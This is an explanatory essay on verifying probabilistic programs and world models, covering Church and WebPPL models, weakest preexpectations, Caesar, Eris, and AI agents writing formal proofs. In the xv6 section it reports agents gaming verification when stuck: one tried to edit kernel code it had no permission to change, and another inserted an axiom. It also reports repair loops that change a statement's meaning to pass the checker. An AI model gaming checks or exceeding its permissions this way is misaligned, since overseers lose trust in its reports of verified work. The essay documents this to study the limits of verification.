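Researchers used to have to write a new program for every new domain. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving this job to a language model. Codex, a model trained on computer code, translated English sentences into Church. For example, "Josh won against Lio" became a condition on the result of a match, and a question about who was stronger became a query. Church then calculated the answer by rejection sampling. The paper covers tug-of-war, family trees, objects on a table, and people's goals and plans. It also considers how language could define new concepts or whole new models. The paper describes itself as prospective and uses examples chosen for simplicity and clarity, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

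Two years later, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, using the language model Llama-3.1-70B to write WebPPL programs for stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. The model first translated the observations and questions into code, then described in English what else might matter and how everything was related, and finally wrote the program. At the earlier stages it produced several candidates and scored them itself. At the last stage the system used the first program that ran and returned an answer.

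People and programs answered the same eight questions about each story, such as how strong an athlete was, how much effort she had made in one match and who would win the next. The researchers ran three experiments:

| Information in the story | Stories | People judging |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation of what affects the result | 18 | 78 |
| Relevant factors named but not explained | 18 | 80 |
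| The same, plus new details invented by other people | 9 | 20 |

For the third experiment, another 20 people had supplied details that would change their own predictions, such as a pulled shoulder muscle or an energy drink. The hand-written programs from the first two experiments had no variables for these details, so they could not take them into account.

The average judgements from the generated programs generally matched people's about as well as two random halves of the participants matched each other. Llama did worse overall, whether it answered directly or reasoned in English first, and the gap was largest with the invented details. For example, it sometimes reversed its judgement of a fast runner after one surprising defeat. In the biathlon, however, Llama alone matched people about as well as the programs, perhaps because the participants were unfamiliar with the sport.

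Human judgements were noisy, so matching them is a fairly easy test to pass. Wong and colleagues also found mistakes when they read the generated code. In one case the English description made the result depend on the team's average speed, but some programs didn't calculate an average. Many programs also failed to represent that an injury affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied a library of functions for before and after. For verification, such mistakes matter more than the average fit, because a program that runs can still contain a false theory, and the final step would not detect it.

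The comparison with Llama alone may also be out of date. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to be better both at answering such questions and at writing programs, and they left open which improvement would matter more. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) extends this line of work to models of what other people think and want.

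### Small models and a large kitchen

Researchers built most of these programs by hand for small, tidy domains, a fair criticism that they largely accept. Wong and colleagues write that each earlier model works only in the narrow setting it was designed for. Chandra and colleagues add that no existing model is in itself a theory of mind, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism.

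Chandra and colleagues suggest that the language memo can itself be the theory. Its rules determine which programs about people make sense, while knowledge about walls, bars or cups comes from elsewhere. This answers the complaint that every situation needs its own theory, and the compiler's checks would catch the mistake where the robot seems to know which cup Ana wants. But these rules would be a very weak environment assumption, because they exclude people who act on information they don't have but leave open whether Ana wants tea once a day or once an hour.

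Language models reduce the work of writing a program for each situation, and the invented details in the third experiment show that they can go beyond what a designer planned. People still have to do some of this work by hand. Llama's instructions included complete programs for the other two sports, and the programs it wrote stayed close to these examples. It had difficulty inventing new building blocks when a story needed them.

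Writing a new program for each situation also creates a problem for proofs, which need a fixed assumption about the environment. If a language model on the robot writes a new theory of Ana every morning, a proof about yesterday's program doesn't cover today's. It seems more promising to have the language model draft one large program before the robot leaves the factory.

Even then, a good match with human judgements would not be enough, because a program could reproduce everyone's guesses about Ana and still be wrong about her. One of its assumptions is that she reaches for the cup with probability 0.8 when she wants tea. Measuring this probability to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,500 independent occasions on which she wants tea, and somebody has to ask her each time whether she does. At five occasions a day, this would take about ten months.

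## Proving properties of probabilistic programs

Even if somebody has measured every probability in the program about Ana, the designer still has to prove that the robot keeps to the owner's limit in the kitchen the program describes. Simulation is not enough because it can only estimate how often the robot fails.

### Working backwards from the result

In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra introduced a method for proving properties of ordinary programs by working backwards. The programmer starts with a condition that should hold when the program stops, then works from the last instruction to the first to find the weakest starting condition that guarantees it. For example, if at least one clean cup should be left after the robot takes one away, there must be at least two beforehand.

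Dexter Kozen, and later Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, adapted the method to programs with random choices. They replaced the condition with a number f that depends on the state of the program, such as how many clean cups are left. The weakest preexpectation wp[P](f) is the average value of f after the program P has run from a given starting state. If f is 1 when an event has happened and 0 when it hasn't, this average is the probability of the event.

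Katoen (2024), in *Dijkstra Goes Random*, gives one rule for each kind of instruction:

| Instruction | Value before it, if f is the value after it |
|---|---|
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
| P, then Q | wp[P](wp[Q](f)) |
| if b then P else Q | wp[P](f) if b is true, wp[Q](f) if b is false |
| P with probability p, otherwise Q | p · wp[P](f) + (1 − p) · wp[Q](f) |
| while b, do P | the least X with X = wp[P](X) if b is true and X = f if b is false |

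Katoen's example is a program that adds 5 to x with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets x to 10. The average value of x afterwards is 4/5 · (x + 5) + 1/5 · 10, or 4x/5 + 6. The probability that x ends up as 10 is 1 if x started at 5 and 1/5 otherwise.

Loops are the hard case because the unknown X appears on both sides of the equation, which can then have many solutions. Suppose a robot keeps checking a sensor until it gets a reading, but the sensor is dead. If X is the probability that the robot wrongly removes a cup, the equation is X = X, and every probability from 0 to 1 solves it. The right answer is the least solution, zero, because the robot waits forever and never removes anything.

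### A sensor that tries again

Now suppose the sensor works and somebody is about to use the cup. Each check gives no reading with probability 0.1, in which case the robot checks again. A check wrongly gives "free" with probability 0.001 and correctly gives "in use" with probability 0.899.

```
reading = none
while reading == none:
    reading = none     with probability 0.1
              free     with probability 0.001
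              in_use   with probability 0.899
if reading == free: remove the cup
```

Let I be 1 if the reading is "free", 0 if it is "in use" and 1/900 if there is no reading yet. To test whether I solves the loop's equation, take one pass through the loop, starting without a reading:

0.1 · 1/900 + 0.001 · 1 + 0.899 · 0 = 1/9,000 + 9/9,000 = 1/900.

The pass leaves the value unchanged, so I is an invariant of the loop. Under a rule called Park induction, the true probability is at most I if a pass never raises the average of I above its starting value. The bound here is 1/900.

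An unchanged value does not by itself prove a lower bound. With the dead sensor, 1/2 is also an invariant, although the true probability is zero. Katoen gives a rule by Hark and colleagues that also requires the loop to finish in a finite time on average and each pass to change the invariant by a limited amount on average. The sensor loop takes 10/9 checks on average, and I always lies between 0 and 1, so both conditions hold and the chance of a wrong removal is exactly 1/900.

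This breaks the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000, although an engineer who tested single checks would find only one wrong "free" in 1,000. Every empty reading leads to another check that could be wrong, and a single retry raises the probability to 0.0011. At twenty occasions a day, the robot would take a cup about every 45 days instead of every 50. To meet the limit with unlimited retries, the sensor could be wrong in at most 9 of 10,000 checks. The robot could also meet the limit by leaving the cup alone after an empty reading.

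The program also assumes the checks are independent. If steam from the kettle causes both empty readings and wrong ones, a check that follows an empty reading is more likely than usual to be wrong, and the true figure is higher than 1/900.

Repeating a check until it gives a reading is a form of rejection sampling, so conditioning a single check on giving a reading produces the same answer. A single check gives a wrong "free" with probability 0.001 and some reading with probability 0.9, so the conditional probability of a wrong "free" is 0.001/0.9, or 1/900. The rule for an observation replaces f by zero in every run that contradicts the observation. Dividing the resulting average by the probability that a run fits the observation gives the conditional average of f. Proving an upper bound on this ratio requires an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator.

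### Harder than the halting problem

Other short loops are much less obvious. One of Katoen's programs starts with x = 1. As long as x is positive, it tosses a fair coin and either adds 2 to x or subtracts 1. Let r be the probability that x ever gets from its present value to the value one below. Either the first toss takes it there, or x goes up by two and then has to come down three times, so

r = 1/2 + r³/2.

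The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and about 0.618. The probability that the program terminates is again the least solution, so the program runs for ever with a probability of about 38 per cent.

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, proved exactly how hard such questions are in general. If an ordinary program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but no finite run can show that a probabilistic program halts with probability 1. A proof must show that, for every positive margin, the probability that the program is still running falls below that margin after some number of steps.

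Their proof combines infinitely many halting questions in one program. Given any ordinary program Q, with its possible inputs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the new program tosses a coin until the first tails, counts the heads and runs Q on the input with that number. Every input has a positive probability of being chosen, so the new program halts with probability 1 exactly if Q halts on every input.

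Even an oracle that could settle every ordinary halting question would only half solve this problem. One could use it to check whether Q halts on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. If Q runs forever on some input, this search will eventually find that input, but if Q halts on every input, the search will continue forever without confirming it.

The table gives the levels of difficulty, with Q's halting problem at the top. Σ means the claim begins with "there is", and Π means it begins with "for every". The number is how many such phrases alternate. Each question is as hard as any at its level.

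| Question | What one has to show | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt on this input? | There is a number of steps after which it has halted | Σ₁ |
| Is an average outcome above q? | There is a number of steps after which the finished runs alone exceed q | Σ₁ |
| Is it below q? | There is a margin by which the finished runs stay below q for every number of steps | Σ₂ |
| Is it exactly q? | It is neither above q nor below q | Π₂ |
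| Does the program halt with probability 1? | For every margin, there is a sufficient number of steps | Π₂ |
| Is its average running time finite? | There is a limit that holds for every number of steps | Σ₂ |
| Is it finite for every input? | For every input, there is such a limit | Π₃ |

Determining whether an ordinary program halts on every input is harder than determining whether it halts on one given input. For a probabilistic program, determining whether it halts with probability 1 is equally hard in both cases, because the program can choose its input at random.

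For running times, Kaminski and Katoen use a program that simulates Q on one input after another and tosses a coin after each step to decide whether to continue. When Q halts on an input after x tosses, the program takes 2^x extra steps. The probability of reaching that point is 1/2^x, so each input on which Q halts adds at least one step to the average running time. The average is therefore infinite if Q halts on every input, and finite if Q runs forever on one.

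A finite average running time can also be lost when two programs run in sequence. Katoen gives a program that keeps doubling a number, tossing a coin to decide when to stop, and a second program that counts down from a given number to zero. Each has a finite average running time. If the second counts down from the number the first produces, the average running time of the whole is infinite, because the number is 2^k with probability 1/2^k, so every k adds the same amount to the average.

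The owner's limit is slightly easier to check because it allows a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. A program breaks the limit only if the probability is higher, and adding up finished runs will eventually show that. In the sensor loop, two passes are enough, because the runs that have ended by then already add up to 0.0011. If a program meets the limit, adding up runs may never prove it, just as running an ordinary program, however long, can't prove that it will never halt.

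We can still prove properties of particular programs. A robot that gives up after ten checks always halts, and we can verify that 1/900 is an invariant of one loop without an algorithm that works for all programs.

### Caesar

Caesar, an open-source verifier, checks invariants of this kind automatically. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes five years of work on it. The user writes the program, the bound to be proved and a proof rule for each loop, usually with an invariant. Caesar works backwards through the program and turns the claim into inequalities between formulas, which it passes to Z3, a general-purpose solver. It then reports a successful verification, a counterexample or "unknown". For the sensor loop, the user would supply the value 1/900, and Z3 would only have to do the arithmetic.

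Caesar can prove upper and lower bounds on probabilities, average values and average running times, and it can prove that a program halts with probability 1. Schröer and colleagues' main example is a protocol that sends a number of packets over an unreliable channel. It tries each packet up to a maximum number of times, and each attempt fails with probability 0.01. They prove that the protocol gives up on some packet with probability at most

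1 − (1 − 0.01^tries)^packets.

With 1,000 packets and three tries each, this probability is just under 1 in 1,000, and the formula also covers any other number of packets and tries. Retries help here because the program always detects a lost packet, whereas the robot's sensor can misclassify a cup that someone needs as free.

The user has to choose a proof rule that suits the purpose. Park induction can prove an upper bound, but a failed attempt might only mean that the invariant was badly chosen. To refute an upper bound, the user can unroll the loop a fixed number of times, as in the two passes that exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000. Caesar warns users when a rule is unsound for their purpose.

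Methods for verifying ordinary programs don't always work for probabilistic ones. A standard verifier handles a procedure call by checking what the procedure requires and then assuming what it guarantees, without looking at its code. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) shows that this can give wrong results for averages. In its example, one procedure aborts half the time and otherwise leaves x alone, so it halves the average of x. A second procedure calls the first, and the standard method accepts the false claim that this second procedure doesn't lower the average. Caesar's language has an extra instruction that turns such a partial success into a failure.

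The 2023 paper also tested Caesar on 41 programs of 19 to 270 lines, most of which a separate tool had generated from annotated programs in a simpler language. Caesar verified 40 of them, taking 0.2 seconds on average. The longest of these had 224 lines, and Caesar ran out of time on the 270-line program. Schröer and colleagues report that other researchers have since used Caesar to show that Ben-Or's protocol, with which several computers reach agreement by tossing coins, halts with probability 1 as long as no computer has to wait for ever. Schröer and colleagues give no new measurements, because the field has no stable collection of test problems.

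Users don't need invariants for a program with finitely many states. Caesar can translate many such programs for the model checker Storm, which calculates the probabilities directly. People still have to find the invariants for other loops, although the team plans to add tools that search for them.

Caesar can draw random numbers only from discrete distributions. A method from 2025 handles continuous distributions by dividing the range into small pieces and bounding the average with a sum over the pieces. Researchers have used it to prove bounds for the sum of several random numbers between 0 and 1. Schröer and colleagues expect difficulties with larger projects, particularly in machine learning, because these rely heavily on continuous distributions.

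### Paying for errors with credits

Eris is a logic for proving bounds on a program's probability of error. It treats this probability as a budget of "error credits" (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024, *Error Credits*). If a proof starts with ε credits, the program crashes or returns a wrong result with probability at most ε. The person writing the proof can split the credits, save them for later or use them for a step that might fail.

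At a random choice, the person writing the proof can give each outcome a different number of credits, as long as their average, weighted by probability, equals the number she had before. The proof for the sensor loop starts with 1/900 of a credit. If the check gives no reading, the proof continues with 1/900. A wrong "free" gets a whole credit, which is enough to allow an error that is certain to happen, and "in use" gets nothing. The average is the same sum as before, 0.1 · 1/900 + 0.001 = 1/900.

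Older logics added up the worst case for each step. Suppose a robot clears between 0 and 8 cups, with each number equally likely, and makes a mistake with probability ε on each cup. Adding the worst cases bounds the probability of any mistake at 8ε, while Eris gives a bound of 4ε because the robot clears four cups on average.

A version of Eris for termination uses credits in the same way. The proof starts with ε credits, where ε can be any positive number, and gives them all to the outcome "no reading". That outcome has probability 0.1, so the credits are multiplied by ten. After enough empty readings the proof has a whole credit, which allows for even a loop that never ends. The loop therefore fails to end with probability at most ε. Since this holds for every positive ε, the loop ends with probability 1. Aguirre and colleagues use this version to prove that several rejection samplers terminate.

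The largest examples that Aguirre and colleagues verify are data structures. A hash function assigns a number to each key, and two keys collide if they get the same number. With a billion possible numbers, the first key cannot collide with anything, while the thousandth collides with a probability of about one in a million. In Eris, a proof can allow every key the average probability over the thousand keys, about one in two million, and save what the early keys don't need for the later ones. Programmers who use the hash function then don't need to know how many keys it already holds. Aguirre and colleagues use this hash function to verify a hash table that grows as it fills, and a checker for Merkle trees, which people use to detect corrupted data.

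Eris covers a richer programming language than Caesar, with functions that take other functions as arguments and memory that the program can change, but it automates much less of the proof work. People write the proofs and the proof assistant Coq checks them, so nobody has to trust a solver such as Z3. In 2025, part of the same group published Coneris, which extends the approach to programs that run several tasks at once. The language of Eris has no instruction for conditioning on an observation and can draw only whole numbers at random, so Eris suits the code around a model of Ana better than the model itself.

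### Continuous quantities and observations

A logic for the model itself needs both features. *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Sato, Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) presents a family of three logics, called PPV, for languages like Church. The most basic one deals with mathematical statements about programs, the second follows the structure of a single program, and the third compares two programs, for example to show that they give similar results.

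In one example, a program draws two numbers between 0 and 1 and then observes that the first is below 0.5 or the second is above 0.5. Given this observation, the probability that the first number is above 0.5 is 1/3, because three quarters of all pairs satisfy the observation and one quarter satisfy it with a first number above 0.5. PPV has a proof rule for dividing these two proportions, so the derivation follows the informal argument almost line by line.

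Another proof concerns the simplest inference method, which estimates an average by taking the mean of n samples. Sato and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(nε²), where σ² is the variance. In the tea program, Ana reaches for the cup with probability 0.8 when she wants tea, so the variance is 0.16. This bound requires 8,000 occasions, instead of the earlier 1,500, for an estimate within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, but it holds for every distribution with that variance.

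These programs are only a few lines long, and the larger examples are individual algorithms from statistics and machine learning. People write the proofs by hand from axioms about probability. Sato and colleagues assume that every program halts and that no observation has probability zero. They describe PPV as an initial step towards practical tools. In 2022 Michikazu Hirata, Yasuhiko Minamide and Sato formalised the core of PPV and the proof about estimated averages in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

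### Verifying the inference

Even if the robot has a correct model of Ana, the program that calculates what she probably wants can contain mistakes.

For a Bayesian network, weakest preexpectations give the exact answer. Katoen writes rejection sampling for the network as a loop and works backwards through it. The same approach shows how long the sampling would take. For Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 56 variables, one sample that fits five observations takes about 500,000 steps on average, and calculating this took 0.63 seconds. Katoen notes that for other real networks, one sample can take more than 10^15 attempts. A robot's sampler might therefore be correct but too slow to use.

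Several groups have verified programs that carry out inference or prepare a model for it. Zar, which Alexander Bagnall, Gordon Stewart and Anindya Banerjee published in 2023, compiles discrete programs with loops and observations into samplers that use only fair coin tosses. They proved in Coq that the samplers produce results with the right probabilities. That year, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan published ProbCompCert, a compiler for part of Stan with Coq proofs for several of its main steps. While working on the proofs, they found an error in Stan's reference manual.

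Variational inference is harder to verify because it is approximate by design. In 2020 Wonyeol Lee, Hangyeol Yu and colleagues examined a standard version that Pyro uses. The user supplies a model and a guide, Pyro's name for the family of simpler distributions. The algorithm follows the gradient of a score for how well the guide fits. Lee and colleagues worked out the conditions needed for this score to exist and for the search to converge, and found some that the algorithm relies on without checking.

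For example, the guide must not produce values that the model excludes. Suppose a model of the kitchen draws the number of minutes until Ana comes back from a distribution over positive numbers, but the guide uses a normal distribution. The guide will sometimes produce a negative number, which has probability zero under the model. The score is then undefined, because it requires the logarithm of that probability and zero has no logarithm.

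Lee and colleagues built an automatic analysis that checks whether the guide and model allow the same values. They applied it to eight representative examples from Pyro's website, some of which contained neural networks. Six passed, one had a bug and one used the inference algorithm in a non-standard way. People learn the language from these examples, so mistakes of this kind are probably common in other code. Passing the check means only that the algorithm's objective is well defined, not that the resulting approximation is good.

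Another approach is to calculate bounds that are certain to contain the right answer. Suppose nobody knows on what share of days Ana wants tea, all shares are equally likely, and she wanted tea on the one day observed so far. We want the probability that the share is above one half. To bound it, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into four equal pieces. If the share is between 0.5 and 0.75, for instance, the probability of the observation is also between 0.5 and 0.75. Using the lowest probability in each piece of the upper half and the highest in each piece of the lower half gives a lower bound of 0.625. The opposite choice gives an upper bound of 0.875. The exact answer is 0.75. With 100 pieces, the bounds are 0.745 and 0.755.

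In 2022 Raven Beutner, Luke Ong and Fabian Zaiser published GuBPI, a tool that automates this kind of reasoning for programs with continuous choices and recursion. Its bounds can show that a sampler's output is wrong. But the number of pieces multiplies with each random quantity, so ten quantities with 100 pieces each give 10^20 combinations. GuBPI has better methods for some programs, but this growth still limits what it can handle.

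Zaiser and colleagues followed this in 2025 with fully automatic bounds for discrete programs with loops. Their simpler method unrolls a loop a fixed number of times and allows for every possible result in the runs that haven't finished. After five passes through the sensor loop, the wrong removals have a probability of 0.0011111, and the unfinished runs have a probability of 0.00001. The answer lies between 0.00111 and 0.00113, which is enough to show that the robot breaks the owner's limit, and nobody has to work out the number 1/900 first.

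### The size of what people have verified

The largest program that Caesar verified in the 2023 tests had 224 lines, while the original seL4 proof covered 8,700 lines of C. Katoen's analysis of sampling times covered a Bayesian network with 1,041 variables, but such a network becomes a program with one simple loop. LLaMA2-7B, which is small by current standards, has seven billion weights, and none of the methods above comes close to proving what such a model does. The analysis of Pyro programs could include neural networks only because it dealt with which values are possible, not how likely they are.

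Program size matters less for an environment assumption. The main statements of NET-VISA, the model that helps detect nuclear tests, fit on half a page, and a useful program about Ana's habits might be no longer than the programs that Caesar handles in a fraction of a second. The camera and its trained network are too large to include, so the sensor loop replaces them with three probabilities, which have to come from tests.

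Those tests can require many checks if the design leaves no room for error. The sensor loop meets the owner's limit if a check is wrong 9 times in 10,000 but exceeds it at 10 times in 10,000, and telling these two rates apart takes roughly 400,000 independent checks. A sensor that is wrong only once in 2,000 checks would lead to a wrong removal in 1 case out of 1,800. The proof would then hold even if the sensor's error rate were measured fairly roughly, as long as the checks are as independent as the program assumes.

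## What changes when AI systems write the proofs

People wrote the proofs about seL4, Certigrad and the hash tables in Eris by hand. This work used to limit how much software anyone could verify, but AI systems can now do much of it. Klein and colleagues estimate that the first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools, or roughly one person-year for every 435 lines of C. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies the effort of writing proofs, more than any gap in the theory, as the reason verified software is still rare.

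### Why nobody has to trust the author

A proof assistant uses a small program, the proof checker, to examine each step. If the checker is correct, the proofs it accepts are valid regardless of the author's skill or honesty. A language model that fails 99 times out of 100 is therefore still useful if the hundredth proof passes.

An author can still cheat by adding a premise. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and in the verification languages Dafny and Verus a programmer can assume something false and then prove anything from it. Whoever runs the system therefore has to control which premises a proof may use.

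### Writing, checking and repairing

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs with proofs for most of them. One task is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones, and that its value be the sum of the two inputs. The procedure is the same for every task:

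1. The model receives the specification, with gaps where the program and the proof should go.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script rejects answers that contain known tricks, such as false assumptions, and inserts the rest into the original file, so that the model can't alter the specification.
4. The checker examines the whole file. If it finds no errors, the task is solved.
5. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times in most tasks.

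Suppose the model's first program adds the digits in pairs without carrying, so that 1 + 1 gives the list [2]. The value is right, but 2 is not a binary digit, so the proof fails. The error message points to the problem, and the next version returns [0, 1]. If the specification had required only the right value, the checker would have accepted the first program.

The table gives the share of tasks that the models solved.

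| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, as Caesar does, so the model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. The models date from 2025, and progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only the hints, the best model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

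Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on 43 whole projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write all the code in a project and prove every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten projects were too hard for every agent. The agents tended to prove each specification separately, but the hard projects required a shared library of intermediate results.

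### An operating system in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed for verification. In the 102-day project, the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), which checked them.

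One of the theorems guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, even if the power fails and the computer restarts in between. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it covers the assembly and start-up code that the seL4 proof assumes is correct, and it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It doesn't show that the system will display anything, or that one program can't spy on another.

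People still did a lot of the thinking. The agents were poor at inventing abstractions. For the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. The instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

The agents also cheated when they were stuck. One couldn't prove a property of the function that allocates files, so it tried to change the kernel's source code, but it had no permission to alter the official code. In another attempt, an agent added an axiom, which an automatic report of all the axioms exposed. The property turned out to be unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel, one of 11 that the project found in xv6 and its programs.

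*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all of which AI agents wrote and verified. The verifier GNATprove settled 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption scheme had taken a junior developer about six weeks, while the agents needed about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison only illustrative. For most of the code, the proofs rule out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, but don't show that the code computes the right thing.

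Neither xv6 nor Philipp's collection contains a trained network or a probabilistic program. The vericoding tasks closest to machine learning come from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical array library that many machine-learning programs use. In the larger of two sets, at least one model solved 78 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 56 per cent in Verus and 8 per cent in Lean. Each task is a single function on arrays, so solving them is still far from verifying a program that trains a model.

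### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. The model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof.

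Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean rejects an argument that contains a sign error, but it can accept a proof when the error is in the statement being proved. Leech and colleagues write that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. They consider a mismatch unlikely for one of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library.

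### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it means what somebody intended, which a proof checker can't test.

The statement "there is a cup that is at least as large as every cup" is true of any nonempty, finite set of cups, and proving it takes a little work. If a translator swaps the order of "there is" and "every", the statement becomes "for every cup, there is a cup that is at least as large", which is trivially true because every cup is as large as itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that people may cite such a trivial fact as if it were the deep theorem. A successful proof does not reveal the swap, since both statements are provable.

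Philipp's software had a more serious fault of this kind. When two computers set up a secure connection with the SSH protocol, each derives the same secret keys from several values joined in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. Every proof obligation passed because none concerned the order, and the connection opened normally. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

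In the xv6 project, an early theorem stated that the file system survives crashes. It was true, but only because it assumed that the computer restarts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't show that saved files would survive a restart. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full. It came up when they asked whether all the parts of the project were finished. The final theorem does cover files that persist.

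### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198 of them. Human reviewers judged 54 of those 198 (27 per cent) wrong.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together attempted 454 translations, of which an automatic judge rejected 54. Two AI models reviewed the rejected translations and found only four errors, about 1 per cent of all attempts. The real rate may be higher, because the judge sometimes accepts a wrong translation and because one of the reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5, was assessing some of its own work.

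The repair loop works well for proofs when the model cannot change the statement, because only a real proof satisfies the checker. When the model also writes the statement, the loop can damage it, because the model can remove an error message by changing the statement's meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that feedback from Lean accounted for most of their agent's gain in valid translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed their test of meaning.

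*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the repair loop had silently corrected it. The same could happen with a robot's specification. An owner might ask that the robot never move while someone is in the kitchen, and also that it hand Ana her cup. If the translator drops one of these demands, the specification will be consistent, but the owner won't learn that the two conflict.

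People make such mistakes too, and benchmarks contain them. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found reference translations that state a different proposition from the original. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the programs that had passed their checker. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poorly translated ones.

Checking the translation of a whole theory is harder than checking single statements, because the meaning of a formula depends on the definitions it uses. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore match each phrase of the original with its formal counterpart and list the assumptions behind each match. They present their 460 examples as a test for automatic judges, for which the task is still difficult. Even if only 1 per cent of translated statements are wrong, independently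 of each other, a theory of the kitchen with 100 statements has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

### Is labour still the main obstacle?

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* argues that the main obstacle to verification was the effort of writing proofs. If so, AI systems have largely removed it for some kinds of software. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. This seems realistic for operating systems and cryptography, where published standards already describe most of what a program should do. Maintenance also takes less work. Any change to the xv6 source alters the whole compiled program and breaks many proofs, but an agent repaired them within several hours each time.

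The opposing view is that making proofs easy to produce only shifts the difficulty to specifications and models of the world. Philipp, for example, sees checking the specification against the standard as the main task left to people. This is much less work than it may sound. To know what the xv6 theorem about the screen means, a sceptic has to read about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions and 21,000 lines of the official hardware model, but none of the million lines of proof.

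Specifications also become easier to test when proofs take little effort. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they told an agent to prove it, expecting the attempt to fail and show them where the specification was wrong. A proof attempt that got stuck also exposed a mistake in the official hardware model, which allowed one processor core to restore a memory entry that another had just deleted. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and this uncovered errors that human reviewers had missed.

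But this kind of testing only finds conflicts within what somebody has already formalised. It worked for the hardware because the engineers had written down how a processor should behave, so a wrong entry in the model contradicted the rest. If a model of the kitchen gives a probability of 0.8 that Ana reaches for the cup when she wants tea, and the true figure is 0.6, the error will not block any proof.

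For the home robot, the second view is therefore closer to the truth. Agents could write long proofs about the robot's control program, or search for the kind of short argument about a trained network that Gross and colleagues worked out by hand. They could also draft the theory of Ana, as language models already do for small stories. But measuring how often the sensor is wrong or how often Ana wants tea would still require observations.

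## Proposals to prove an AI system safe relative to a model of the world

Several researchers want to put such observations into a formal model of the world, state how uncertain the model is, and prove AI systems safe relative to it. In the boldest version, machines would carry out only actions that come with a proof.

### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore let an AI system they do not trust write both a program and the proof of its safety, as long as the system cannot alter the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

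Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems first discover useful algorithms, mostly by training neural networks, and then rewrite what the networks learned as ordinary code, because they consider the inner workings of a language model far too messy to verify. They expect little loss of performance. Neural networks are easy to train because small changes to the weights have gradual effects, but this advantage no longer matters after training. The code would carry its own proof, an idea that George Necula proposed in 1998 as "proof-carrying code".

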